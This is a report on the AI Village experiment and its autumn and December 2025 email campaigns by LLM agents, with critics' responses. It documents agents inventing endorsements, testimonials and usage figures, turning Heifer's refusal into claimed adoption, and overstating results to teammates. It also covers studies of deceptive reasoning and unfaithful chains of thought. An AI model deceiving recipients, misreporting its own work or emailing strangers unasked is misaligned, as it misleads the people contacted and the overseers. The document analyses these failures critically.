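The organizers' correction covered what the agents wrote but not how many people they wrote to. Sonnet ran a large email campaign, making up most of the addresses, and wrote a message to Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Opus 4.1 sent more than 25 personalized emails to professors at MIT, Stanford, Harvard and other universities, mentioning their research. According to AI Digest, almost none of these got a response.

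Other channels were little help. LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter had all banned Gemini. o3 spent an hour waiting for a confirmation email from Hacker News after leaving the "I am not a robot" box unticked. One human helper posted the survey on one Discord server instead of the eight the agents had in mind.

Tekofsky nevertheless calls Twitter, email and human helpers the most effective methods. If AI Digest is right about the emails to professors, most of the 39 participants probably came through Sonnet's Twitter post and so already followed the agents. The respondents were mainly men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees, which is consistent with this.

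When Opus 4.1 exported the results on the last day, it found no record of any experimental conditions. The agents had planned to assign participants to groups by the last digit of their birth year. The survey asked for that digit, but nobody had built the step that would use it to assign them. All 39 people had answered the same questions, so the agents had no groups to compare. Gemini wrote a final report on the study's errors.

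Tekofsky calls getting 39 participants "no mean feat" and points out that students often make similar mistakes in their first experiments. That is a fair judgment of the agents' recruiting, but the participants gave their time to a study that had no scientific value. The organizers had caught the false promises, which were visible on the form, but to find the missing step, someone would have had to test the survey before volunteers saw it.

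### How the targets rewarded contact

For an agent with one of these goals, another message could bring in a donor, a guest, a buyer or a participant. A failed message took up the recipient's time but didn't lower the agent's total. False claims could also help the agent. If someone bought a sticker because of the mystery discount, the sale counted towards Opus's profit like any other. This could happen without the organizers encouraging exaggeration, as long as they counted sales and left the method to the agent.

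The agents' behavior fits this explanation only in part. In the spring, they had a target of 100 guests but sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days, partly because they spent so much time on spreadsheets, documents and a list that did not exist. Opus 4 published in large numbers once it found a site with almost no obstacles. By September, Claude agents could write to dozens of people within a two-week goal, though many of the addresses were wrong.

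Writing to more people did not help much either. The donations came mainly from people already watching. The event's host was one of Sonnet's Twitter followers, and many of the guests were the host's acquaintances. The emails to influencers and professors produced almost nothing. A human campaigner would probably have noticed this and put more effort into the existing audience.

It was hard for the agents to notice this because they kept poor track of results. Opus believed it had 40 orders when it had 24, o3 overlooked all eight of its sales, and the team looked for 93 imaginary contacts while real sign-ups went unread. An agent can count the messages it has sent without knowing what they achieved. The organizers could read the order pages and the sign-up form, so they could give the agents information missing from the agents' own notes, as Binksmith did with the lost responses.

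Human advice also makes it harder to judge what the agents achieved by themselves. Tekofsky writes that many of their most effective actions in the fundraiser, the event and the experiment followed prompts from people. Binksmith proposed the park, and the organizers recommended the recruitment channels that worked best in September. The organizers corrected the agents' promises in that recruitment effort while also encouraging them to contact more strangers. Both kinds of advice were compatible as long as someone read what the agents sent. The organizers did this for one survey but did not yet require it for the agents' outreach in general.

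## The outreach emails of autumn 2025 and their false claims

In October and November 2025 the organizers gave the agents two goals that required users, first "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" and then "Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle". Both times the agents built a website and then emailed strangers to promote it. Tekofsky counts about 300 attempted emails from four Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the emails contained false statements, and most went to addresses the agents had made up.

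### From a blocked Reddit campaign to 50 charities

Binksmith set the poverty goal on 20 October. The kickoff message, which AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reproduces, asked the agents to work on nothing else until the next goal. It gave no instructions about contacting people.

The agents decided to help poor people find out which government benefits they could claim. They listed programs such as Medicaid in the US and Bolsa Família in Brazil, then wrote a screener, a web form that compares a person's circumstances with each program's rules. The Brazil page in their first version never worked properly. Opus 4.1 built a separate, working screener that covered six countries and more than 15 programs, but put it online behind a password.

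The agents planned to advertise on Reddit and wanted a human helper to post for them. On 28 October Zak Miller told them they might not get one. Several agents tried to post themselves, but Reddit blocked them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro then told the team to give up on Reddit and write to NGOs instead. Sonnet 4.5 drafted messages to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and to three other organizations. 3.7 Sonnet prepared templates for Oxfam, BRAC and others. By the end of the day the agents had written to more than 50 organizations.

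The next morning the agents found automatic replies, delivery failures and a refusal from the charity Heifer International. They then sent follow-ups, some of which stressed a "TODAY ONLY" deadline, although the website they were offering would not expire that day. They also wrote to at least 20 more organizations, and by 30 October they had contacted everyone on their tracking sheet.

### How Heifer's refusal became an endorsement

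Heifer, which gives livestock and training to poor farming families, was the only NGO to send a real answer. Tekofsky reports that two Heifer representatives replied, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, and that both explicitly said no.

Opus 4.1 understood the reply it received. Sonnet 4.5 also saw that Heifer had declined, but it took getting an answer as a good sign, reasoning that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". The reply did not support this, since the representative had written only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

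Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents in the group chat that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. The agent called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of a product. The other Claude agents accepted the report, began to use it in their own emails, and expanded the claim.

| Agent | What it knew | What it told other organizations |
|---|---|---|
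| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer's refusal, in its own inbox | Heifer found the tool "valuable" and had tested its loading speed; a Senior Director had tried it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5's report in the chat | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more NGOs were about to |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5's report in the chat | Heifer had adopted the tool and saw potential in it for addiction recovery programs |
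| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer's refusal, in its own inbox, and Sonnet 4.5's report | Heifer had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally" |

One of these claims was based on a real test. The agent o3 had tested how fast the screener loaded, but Sonnet 4.5 credited the test to Heifer when it wrote to GiveDirectly. The claims that Heifer had adopted the tool had no such basis.

Opus 4.1's emails are the hardest to explain because the model had the correct information. Its memory recorded both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's talk of social proof. Tekofsky found no plan in its reasoning to exaggerate and suggests "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Opus may instead have simply used whichever note suited a sales pitch, which would have produced the same emails.

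The misreading also appears in AI Digest's public timeline. The entry, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote, lists one refusal instead of two and says Heifer had "at least reviewed the screener". A charity that looked up the campaign there would have found apparent support for the agents' claims.

A month later, an outside observer saw a false report spread between agents in a similar way. In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Zack M. Davis (2025) describes leaving a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, to which Opus replied. Sonnet 4.5 confused the two agents' blogs, looked for the comment on its own and announced in the chat that it didn't seem to exist. Opus 4.5 checked but misread the page and concluded that it had hallucinated its reply. It replied again and published a post about its supposed error. A reader then pointed out that both replies were there. Unlike Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 tried to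 check the report, but it trusted Sonnet's confident claim over its own correct record.

The Heifer emails could have hurt people outside the Village in two ways. A small charity might well give weight to a claim that a large one had adopted the tool. The emails also credited Heifer with an endorsement that its staff had refused to give, and the staff had no reason to know about these messages. The agents got no further replies from NGOs, so there is no sign that anyone acted on the claims.

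### The puzzle game, and the drift after a few emails

The agents started on the puzzle game on 3 November. They copied the format of *Connections*, a *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four groups, and had a version online by 6 November. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* reports that they turned to email on 10 November, following advice to stop waiting and make the game popular. Viewers could no longer post in the chat, so the advice presumably came from the organizers.

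Over five days the agents wrote to games journalists, podcast hosts, technology publications, schools and the wellness programs of healthcare companies. Tekofsky gives examples of what they claimed:

- Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game.
- Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it as a warm-up or a break in class.
- 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials from teachers who did not exist, along with invented figures for how much people played.
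- Sonnet 4.5 told the games channel Wanderbots that it had been following the channel "for years".

This time no agent had misread a reply and passed the mistake on, so the false report about Heifer explains which false claims the agents made in October, but not why they made things up at all. Most of the Claude agents began with accurate emails and started adding false claims after about five to ten, but Sonnet 4.5 invented something from the start.

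Nobody has tested why the drift begins. An agent that writes one pitch after another can see some of its earlier ones, and it may repeat a hopeful phrase from one email as fact in the next. The agents may also have imitated promotional emails, which usually mention satisfied customers and growing numbers, much as they seem to have imitated the promises of university studies in September. Before inventing the figures, 3.7 Sonnet noted only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning, which fits this second explanation. To separate the two explanations, the organizers could have had the same model write its twentieth email with a fresh memory and compared the result.

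The real numbers would not have impressed a journalist. By 14 November the agents' analytics showed 25 visitors in total.

### How many emails arrived

Tekofsky originally wrote in the AI Village newsletter on 21 November that the Claude agents had "sent" about 300 emails, and Willison quoted that wording on 26 December. The organizers later changed it to "attempted to send" and added that only a few dozen emails had reached a human being. The correction lowers the estimate of harm, since a few dozen people received misleading emails rather than 300, but it does not change what the agents were willing to write, because they believed the addresses were real.

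The timeline entries put the poverty campaign at 60 to 70 emails or slightly more and the game campaign at 120 to 150, together well short of 300. They also suggest that far more of the emails arrived. On the first day of the poverty campaign, only three emails bounced, or were returned as undeliverable. In the game campaign, Opus 4.1 reported 6 bounces from 29 emails and Haiku 4.5 reported none from 60.

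Haiku's result is weaker than it looks, because it guessed addresses by putting "wellness@" in front of a healthcare company's domain and counted an email as delivered if it didn't bounce. Some mail systems accept messages to unused addresses, then discard them or hold them as spam. The agents also claimed that 29% of the healthcare emails led to a click, which would be about 17 clicks from 60 emails. But according to the same analytics, only 11 to 14 of the 25 visitors came from email of any kind.

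Tekofsky's estimate is more credible, because the organizers could look inside the mailboxes, while the timeline mostly repeats what agents said in the chat. But Tekofsky does not explain how the team got the figure of "a few dozen". If half of Haiku's 60 emails reached a real inbox, that agent alone would account for most of the few dozen. A researcher with access to the full data could check the estimate by counting the bounce notices.

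### How the other models compare

GPT-5 sent seven outreach emails with the same faults as the Claude agents' emails, including invented endorsements and the claims about Heifer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, and all of them were accurate. o3 sent none.

Tekofsky calls Gemini the most honest agent in the Village up to that point, but seven emails are little evidence. Most of the Claude agents were also accurate in their first five to ten emails, and they attempted about 75 each on average, so Gemini may have stopped before the drift began. Gemini had proposed writing to NGOs but was locked out of its email for most of that campaign, so most of its seven emails were presumably about the game, and it probably had less occasion to repeat the Heifer story. GPT-5's seven emails are a better comparison, and they suggest that volume is not the only cause.

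The Claude agents overstated their success to their teammates as well as to strangers. In a gaming contest, Opus 4.1 reported that it was winning at mahjong when it had not matched a single piece. 3.7 Sonnet announced that it had programmed a working controller for wheeled robots, though it had no robot and had run no tests. GPT-5 was truthful in the gaming contest, as far as Tekofsky could tell. Gemini also overstated its results, but less than the Claude agents did, and it more often gave up.

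o3 did not write to anyone, but Tekofsky guesses that its emails would not have been truthful either. When it lacked information, it tended to make up a plausible substitute and later forget that it had. When it was asked to build a personal website while its memory was empty, it invented a person called Alex Doe as the subject.

o3 also made convenient claims about matters it could have checked. During the event planning that spring, viewers voted on whether it should go on leading the team. o3 announced that it had won without looking at the votes, and 3.7 Sonnet then found that 9 of the 13 were against it.

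### What the agents' reasoning can reveal about intent

Whether the false claims were lies depends on what the models intended. The main evidence of intent is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In November Tekofsky wrote that the team had run 16 models and had not found one that stated an intention to lie and then did so, including in the Claude agents' reasoning about the emails. Tekofsky therefore avoids the word "lies". But a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, cites Tekofsky's post as an example of agents "lying". The commenter is apparently a member of the Village team.

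The false emails led the organizers to search more thoroughly, and in 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought they found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Tekofsky reports in the review of 2025 that these agents gave fake web addresses or claimed actions they had never taken.

The 64 cases show that agents in the Village sometimes make things up knowingly. The agents wrote down what they were going to do and then did it, so the written reasoning and the behavior support each other. The cases amount to about one summary in 1,700, but this is not a rate of dishonesty, because most steps an agent takes are clicks and keystrokes that give it nothing to lie about. Calculating that rate would require counting the occasions on which an agent could have deceived someone.

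These cases do not explain the emails either. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a pattern similar to the cases, in which an agent hides a failure from the person who gave it the task. In one example, an agent cannot download a file because the tool does not work, so it makes up the contents, saves the fabricated file and reports success. A fake web address in the Village's chat is the same kind of deception, aimed at teammates or organizers. The emails instead made claims to strangers, and the agents expressed no intention to deceive when they wrote them.

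That silence is weak evidence of innocence, since models often leave out what influenced them. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave a reasoning model hints along with its questions. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but mentioned helpful hints less than 2% of the time. It rechecked its answers less often when it had helpful hints, which showed that it was using them.

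A written explanation can also be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this with a model that says yes to any question about prime numbers. Asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum, it can write out steps that lead to "yes", but it would have given that answer whatever the steps contained. The Village's organizers faced a further difficulty because they searched summaries, which may omit the one sentence that would have revealed an intention.

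The inbox was more useful than the chain of thought for supervising such agents. Anyone who compared Opus 4.1's claim about Heifer with the reply the model had received would have seen that the claim was false, whether or not the falsehood was deliberate.

### Why no rule followed

The organizers had several chances to restrict the emails before December. Miller was in the chat on 28 October, the day the first campaign began. Eleven days passed between the end of that campaign and the start of the larger one for the puzzle game. Binksmith set the blogging goal on 17 November, and the kickoff message, as AI Digest reproduces it, didn't limit how the agents might approach people. Tekofsky's post described the emails publicly four days later, but the organizers still made no rule.

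The organizers have not published a full account of their reasoning at the time, but the post suggests part of it. It deals with whether the models tell the truth, and presents the emails as funny and puzzling evidence. The original version, quoted by Willison, described the invented addresses as a stroke of luck that "protects us as well". If the organizers saw the emails mainly as a finding about honesty, and believed that few had arrived, they had little reason to treat them as a problem for recipients. Heifer's staff had answered politely, and there is no record of a complaint from anyone else.

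The false claims and the unsolicited contact called for different rules. Telling the agents to state only what they could verify would have addressed the problem Tekofsky described, but they could still have sent accurate emails to any number of strangers. Willison later criticized the post for overlooking the unsolicited contact.

Binksmith explained the delay in a reply to Willison on 26 December, after the thank-you emails had drawn complaints. The agents had not been emailing many people "until recently", Binksmith wrote, so the team had not really worked out what to do about it. This explanation is only partly convincing, because two months had passed since the first emails to NGOs, and Opus 4.1 had written to more than 25 professors in September. Binksmith also conceded that "we probably should have made this prompt change sooner", and named the poverty goal, when the agents began emailing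 organizations, as the right time. An instruction then would have prevented most of the 300 emails, including the whole campaign for the puzzle game, if the agents had followed it.

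## The thank-you emails to well-known programmers in December 2025

The agents still had no rule about writing to strangers when Binksmith set their goal for Christmas week. The kickoff message of 22 December, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), told them to do as many kind and wonderful things as they could for "a variety of different humans" by the end of the week. Binksmith would count an act only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

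The rest of the message was about teamwork. Because there were ten agents, Binksmith recommended that they try many things in parallel and tell one another to split up if several settled on the same attempt. He did not mention email or say whom the agents could contact. The goal ended on 26 December after 19 hours of running time. The agents worked from about 18:00 to 22:00 UTC that week, which is 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. in California.

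In the fundraiser and the merch shops, a donation or sale counted however the agents had obtained it. Under the new condition, an unwanted email did not count, at least on paper. But a stranger had to reply to a thank-you note before it could count, so the agents could only score by taking up more of that person's time. The message also named nobody to check the confirmations, so in practice the agents were left to keep their own count.

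### How the agents came to count sent emails

The agents divided the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would email the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub. Opus sent its first email at 19:22 UTC to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains core-js, a software library that many websites depend on.

The agents tracked their acts in spreadsheets and confirmed each email with "Law M", their checklist for messages sent through Gmail. There was good reason to check, because agents in the Village had often reported emails and other actions that never happened. But the checklist could only establish that an email had left the mailbox. The agents accepted this as confirmation, although the kickoff message had asked for confirmation from the recipient.

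Opus's figures for Christmas Day show that it was counting each sent email as one act. After its third act of the day, its Sent folder held 59 emails. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the discussion that opens with a comment by suralind, copied the agent's closing tally of 17 "verified acts" and 73 emails sent. Opus had therefore sent 14 more emails while completing 14 more acts.

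GPT-5.2 went further in its note to The Carpentries, writing "no reply needed" in both the subject line and the text, as Willison's screenshot shows. This was considerate to the staff, but it also gave up on getting a reply, which was the only thing that would have made the act count under Binksmith's rule.

### The recorded counts

The daily figures come from AI Digest's machine-written timeline entry, except for Opus's total on 25 December, which comes from the agent's own tally.

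| Date | Recorded counts | Recipients named |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December | Opus 11 emails, Haiku 24 | Denis Pushkarev |
| 23 December | Opus 12 emails, Haiku 31, "Claude Sonnet" 14 | craft bloggers |
| 24 December | 118 "verified acts" over three days | Linus Torvalds, Brendan Eich, Paul Graham |
| 25 December | 157 acts in total; Opus 17 that day | Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum, Rob Pike, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Geoffrey Hinton |

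Most of the people named are famous in computing. Torvalds created the Linux operating system. Eich created the programming language JavaScript, van Rossum created Python, and Hejlsberg designed C# and TypeScript. Graham co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator. LeCun, Li and Hinton are among the best-known AI researchers. Haiku wrote to these three researchers and the three people listed for Christmas Eve, and Opus wrote to the three programmers listed for Christmas Day.

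The agents also wrote to many people who are not famous. On the day, another Hacker News commenter, da_grift_shift, complained that they were emailing educators, after-school programs and charities, and linked to three examples in the replay, at 19:52, 20:26 and 21:20 UTC on 25 December.

AI Digest gives the totals of 118 and 157 right after describing Haiku's emails but does not state whether they cover Haiku alone or all ten agents, and the earlier figures do not settle it. Assuming that each of those figures is for a single day, Opus, Haiku and the Sonnet agent together sent 92 emails in the first two days. If 118 is the total for the whole Village, only 26 acts are left for all the agents on Christmas Eve and the other seven before that. If it is Haiku's own total, Haiku must have sent 63 emails on Christmas Eve, twice as many as the day before.

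An "act" could be something other than an email to a stranger. Early in the week, one agent announced that all nine of its teammates had been "appreciated", although Binksmith had asked for kindness towards humans. According to Tekofsky, the agents also responded to requests from viewers and gave technical support. The timeline entry doesn't break the totals down by type or give a figure for bounced emails.

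This is why the most widely repeated number, "hundreds" of emails, is only an estimate. It comes from the short description at the top of the same machine-written entry. *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, an article on the Linux news site It's FOSS, quotes an earlier version in which the agents sent hundreds of emails "to famous programmers". The current version has "developers and educators" instead, but the number is the same. "Hundreds" is an exaggeration if 157 was the total for all the agents, but it is accurate if 157 was Haiku's total alone, because the recorded emails from Opus and the Sonnet agent bring the sum to 211. A researcher with access to the full data could count the emails added to the agents' Sent folders between 22 and 26 December and subtract the bounces.

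### How many people said they were pleased

The agents scored very low under the kickoff message's rule. AI Digest singles out one confirmed positive response, a warm reply from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada about her chair caning business. Blake was presumably one of the craft bloggers on the Sonnet agent's list. The agents took the reply as a sign that their approach worked.

The figure of one is probably too low. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a profile of one of the ten agents, describes three guides that the agent wrote for students who are raising children, on succeeding in college, managing time and finding financial support. The agent sent them to 16 organizations and received several confirmations, including one from the president of the National Parents Union. The organizations had not asked for the guides, but unlike the recipients of the thank-you notes, they could at least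 pass on what they received.

Both accounts come from AI Digest's own website, and they cannot both be complete. The profile may rely on what the agent said about itself, and 3.7 Sonnet had a record of overstating its success. The replies in its inbox would show which account is right. DeepSeek-V3.2 had also received replies by the second day, but they gave feedback rather than thanks. One, from Binksmith, pointed out what seems to have been a link that worked only on the agent's own computer.

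Most recipients did not answer. The agents interpreted the silence optimistically, but spam filters could equally have caught the emails, or recipients could have deleted them in irritation.

### The email to Rob Pike

Pike helped design the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard way of storing text on the internet. He received one of Opus's emails and posted a picture of it on the social network Bluesky. Willison wanted to know how the email had come about but could not easily find the moment in the Village's replay, so he turned to the data behind the replay.

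Willison's browser developer tools showed that the replay page was loading what looked like full transcripts. He used shot-scraper, his own tool, which opens a web page automatically and can save every file the page loads. Claude Code wrote a script to unpack the files, a text search found Pike's name, and Claude Code put the relevant records in order. Willison had loaded the page for Day 265 (22 December), but the files also covered Christmas Day, Day 268. The transcripts were therefore public, but an ordinary visitor would have struggled to find the email in them.

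The records include four messages that Opus posted to the other agents, one after each of its computer sessions.

| Time on 25 December (UTC) | What Opus reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | Found Pike's address in public code records and typed it in; no subject or text yet |
| 18:39:29 | Typed the subject line, but had not checked it on a screenshot |
| 18:42:26 | Entered six paragraphs of text, also unchecked; email not sent |
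| 18:43:34 | Email sent and all checks passed; "Act #3 COMPLETE" |

Pike's picture of the email supports the log. It shows the same subject line and an arrival time of 5:43 a.m., which matches 18:43 UTC in a time zone eleven hours ahead, such as Sydney's in summer. In that time zone it was already 26 December, so the email's opening words, "On this Christmas Day", were out of date. Hawking writes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Pike woke up to the email on Christmas Day, which is correct only in American or European time.

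The email thanked Pike for Go, UTF-8, the operating system Plan 9, two text editors and two books he wrote with Brian Kernighan. It ended by praising him for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. It did not ask him for anything. Unlike the autumn outreach emails, it contained no invented users or endorsements, and it credited Pike with work he actually did.

Opus explained its choice of recipient by calling Pike a "legendary figure" and listing his achievements. In the messages that Willison published, Opus did not consider whether Pike would like to hear from a language model. Hawking describes Pike as a skeptical commentator on the enthusiasm for such models, and that skepticism made him an especially poor choice. Opus could have used its browser to look up his views, though six minutes of work left little time to do so.

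The email to Pike was routine for Opus. It had written to Hejlsberg at 18:14 and to van Rossum at 18:28, and it continued at about one email every 14 minutes until the agents stopped for the day. In its report on the Pike email, it was already considering Eich, Torvalds and Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, as the next recipient. Haiku had written to Eich and Torvalds the day before, so the agents' spreadsheets evidently did not keep Opus from considering people another agent had already thanked. It is unclear whether Eich or Torvalds got a second email.

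### The replies, and when the agents read them

In his post, Pike accused the people behind AI of wrecking the planet and society at enormous expense while having "vile machines" thank him for striving for simpler software. He wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Most of the post was aimed at the AI industry, so the email seems to have triggered his anger without being its only cause. Neither Willison nor AI Digest mentions a reply from Pike to Opus.

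Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, sympathizes with Pike but recalls that he was involved in something similar in the 1980s. He designed Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted to an online discussion group for single people under an invented name. It chose each word from those that had followed the previous two words in other people's posts, and many readers thought a real person had written the results. The program was more deceptive than Opus, which signed its emails as an AI, but it posted to a group where people had come to read messages from strangers, whereas Opus emailed Pike directly.

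Two other programmers complained to the agents directly. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop." Dan Abramov, known for his work on React, a widely used tool for building websites, asked Opus to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and to confirm that it had done so.

AI Digest says Opus found these complaints at 18:10 on 25 December, but it probably found them a day later, ten minutes after Binksmith announced a policy on unsolicited emails at 18:00 on 26 December. An agent reacting to the complaints wrote that they validated "Adam's new policy", which had not been announced on 25 December. Opus's log also shows that it did not email van Rossum until 18:28 on 25 December, although his complaint could have been about an earlier email from another agent.

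A viewer's report is consistent with the later date but does not prove it. In suralind's thread, a commenter called neurostimulant describes opening the Village's page just in time to see an agent email van Rossum, who had replied "stop". The agent then sent him another email to apologize. The thread is about Pike's post, which includes a picture showing the email as four hours old. Pike therefore cannot have published the post before about 22:40 UTC, and the agents had already stopped for the day by then. The commenter must have been watching either a replay or the session of 26 December.

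The order of events matters for judging the agents. In its short description, AI Digest says they changed course after receiving complaints. If the corrected date is right, Binksmith had already forbidden the emails when the agents read the complaints, and there is no evidence that the complaints alone would have stopped them. The apology to van Rossum is a small reason to doubt that they would have, because he had asked the agent to stop and it replied with another email.

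### Why the agents sent so many

One commenter in suralind's thread claimed that the organizers had specifically told the agents to send emails and verify their delivery. The kickoff message contains no such instruction. The organizers have not published the standing prompts, so an instruction there cannot be ruled out entirely, but the goal alone is enough to explain the emails.

Binksmith asked for as many acts as possible and for a variety of people. An agent that wrote to a new person every 15 minutes would therefore be credited with far more acts than one that spent the week helping a single person. The advice to work in parallel did not help much, because several agents divided up the recipients but used the same method. Haiku sent thank-you notes to the AI community, Opus to open-source maintainers and the Sonnet agent to craft bloggers.

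Other kinds of help took far longer. According to the Village's page for Day 265, as quoted by a commenter in the same thread, Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled for three days with code-testing software before it submitted one contribution on GitHub. Email could also be slow. Opus once needed 22 sessions to send a single message, according to the same page. But it managed the email to Pike in four sessions, and once it had a working routine, it could repeat the routine with a different name.

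The routine probably also favored famous people. A language model's training data includes a great deal about Rob Pike, so the model can write six paragraphs about his career without any research. It would need to do research to thank an unknown teacher for something specific. The people who appear most in training data are likely to have full inboxes already. They also have large audiences, which is why one email to Pike drew more attention than all the misleading emails of the autumn.

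The tools quickly told agents that an email had been sent but gave them almost no sign of whether the recipient welcomed it. Within seconds of each email, a notice appeared and the count in the Sent folder rose. Replies came hours later, if they came at all, and an agent had to look for them. Opus's messages to the group show how this shaped its work from one session to the next. When it stopped with only the address and subject line of the email to Pike filled in, it noted that it still had to take the Sent folder from 58 to 59, so its next session began with a target that had nothing to do with Pike himself.

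Binksmith later said more generally that agents often overestimate how much their outreach is worth to people, or fail to take it into account at all. Better information about people might help an agent that overestimates, while one that never considers the recipient's view needs something to make it do so. Opus's messages about Pike fit the second description better, but they are reports to teammates and may leave out reasoning that Opus did elsewhere.

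On 26 December, after Binksmith had ruled out the emails, GPT-5.1 wrote that kindness which people cannot decline is a form of pressure. This suggests that the agents had the idea of consent but no earlier occasion to apply it. The evidence is weak, though, because language models readily produce reasons for a rule they have just received. The claim in AI Digest's machine-written summary that the agents "genuinely wanted to be kind" goes much further, and neither the counts nor Opus's messages could establish it.

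Agents built on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models sent thank-you notes, so the behavior was not limited to one model or one agent's memory. But all ten agents shared a chat and a goal, and they could copy one another's methods and mistakes. The organizers could have tested how much the goal's wording contributed by running it again with a separate group, asking for one act of kindness per agent instead of as many as possible. They did not publish such a comparison, and after 26 December they would have had to lift their own ban to repeat the original version.

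## What critics objected to and how the organizers answered

Much of the criticism of the thank-you emails appeared on 26 December 2025, in Willison's post and on Hacker News. Pike's outburst drew 1,295 comments there within six hours, according to frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News. The critics had different complaints, and a change that resolved one might not resolve the others. For example, if the organizers had put Sage's name on the emails, fewer people would have blamed Anthropic, but the emails would still have interrupted strangers.

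### Strangers bore the cost

In a November 2025 post, Tekofsky treated the false claims in the autumn outreach emails as the main finding. Willison wrote that this "completely misses the point", because agents will obviously make mistakes. He blamed the organizers for letting agents email people outside the experiment without a human reading the emails first. He argued that only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time.

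Better models don't remove the problem. A more accurate agent invents fewer endorsements, but it also finds more working addresses, so more of its emails arrive.

Human review might not have stopped the email to Pike. Binksmith said afterwards that people reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. A reviewer with the same expectations might have approved the email's six polite, mostly accurate paragraphs. Review protects recipients only if the reviewer considers their interests as well as the facts.

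In frontpage's copy of the discussion of Willison's post, a commenter called crawshaw argued that three people at Sage had sent the email with a tool, not an "AI", and named them. Another commenter, dwohnitmok, accepted this but argued that sending 157 bland thank-you notes that asked for nothing was wasteful but hardly a reason to shame people by name, and that a warning would be enough.

That is the best defense anyone offered on this point, although it assumes that all 157 recorded "acts" were emails. It is relevant to how harshly people should judge the organizers, but it isn't an argument against Willison's proposal, because people can think the harm was slight and still want someone to read the emails before they go out.

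### Nobody asked the recipients for consent

On Hacker News, dragonwriter wrote that legitimate research would not directly affect people without their consent. NitpickLawyer replied that this was a lot of fuss about a thank-you email, and that relatives send more meaningless ones at Christmas.

dragonwriter's answer turned to how the agent had found the address. Opus had used a known trick: adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub displays the change as plain text, including its author's email address. dragonwriter considered this a violation of Pike's boundaries even if a person had done it by hand. Other programmers pointed out that Git, the software underneath GitHub, stores a name and address with every change, and that GitHub offers a substitute address to anyone who wants privacy. Pike's address was therefore public in a technical sense, but its presence in a code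 record was not an invitation to write to him.

A commenter called davorak raised a more serious objection to the notice at the bottom of the email, which told recipients that conversations with the agent go online by default. Recipients learned this only when the email arrived, and they could avoid it only by not replying. Van Rossum's "Stop" and Abramov's complaint both appeared on AI Digest's website. NitpickLawyer's reply addresses the burden of reading one email, but not the publication of people's answers.

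da_grift_shift compared the emails to a study by the University of Minnesota, whose researchers had sent deliberately faulty code to the developers of Linux to see whether they would catch it. The comparison is only partly fair. The Minnesota researchers were studying the developers and deceiving them, whereas the Village's organizers were studying agents that identified themselves as AI. But the kickoff message had made the recipients' appreciation the measure of success, so the organizers did intend to use strangers' reactions as a result.

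Ethics committees sometimes allow a study without consent if the risk is slight and the researchers have no other practical way to do it. The risk here was slight, but whether the organizers had another practical way depends on what they wanted to find out.

### A thank-you that nobody meant

Willison wrote that thank-you notes from AI systems "can't possibly feel meaningful", and recalled the backlash against a Google advertisement in which Gemini helps a child write to their hero. suralind compared the email to an employer telling workers one by one about their raises, some of which were about 50 cents a month. In the same thread, hijodelsol objected that the sender doesn't consider the note worth writing personally but expects the recipient to read it personally.

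The best reply came from a commenter, tavavex, who pointed out that no person had decided to thank Pike and then had a machine write the email, so it did not replace a human's thanks. This is correct and answers hijodelsol, but it also implies that there was no gratitude behind the email. davorak saw the facts the same way and concluded that the email was simply spam.

Human review does little to satisfy someone who finds thanks from a machine empty. A commenter called Valodim said that an AI cannot meaningfully thank a human, even if a human checks the message. Language Log, however, mentions an AI-assisted project with tributes to Bell Labs, where Pike worked, and suggests that these may offend him less because a human is involved. Pike has not said whether they do.

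Some recipients of emails from other agents have been more welcoming. Fast Company Middle East reported in March 2026 that the researcher Henry Shevlin had received an email from an AI agent. Shevlin described the "real time emergence of human-AI relationships" and expected AI systems to start more such exchanges. The security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted two emails from self-declared agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026) and called them "vaguely coherent". One listed the obstacles that had kept an agent from signing up for online services, and the other surveyed sign-up forms that contain instructions meant to trip up bots.

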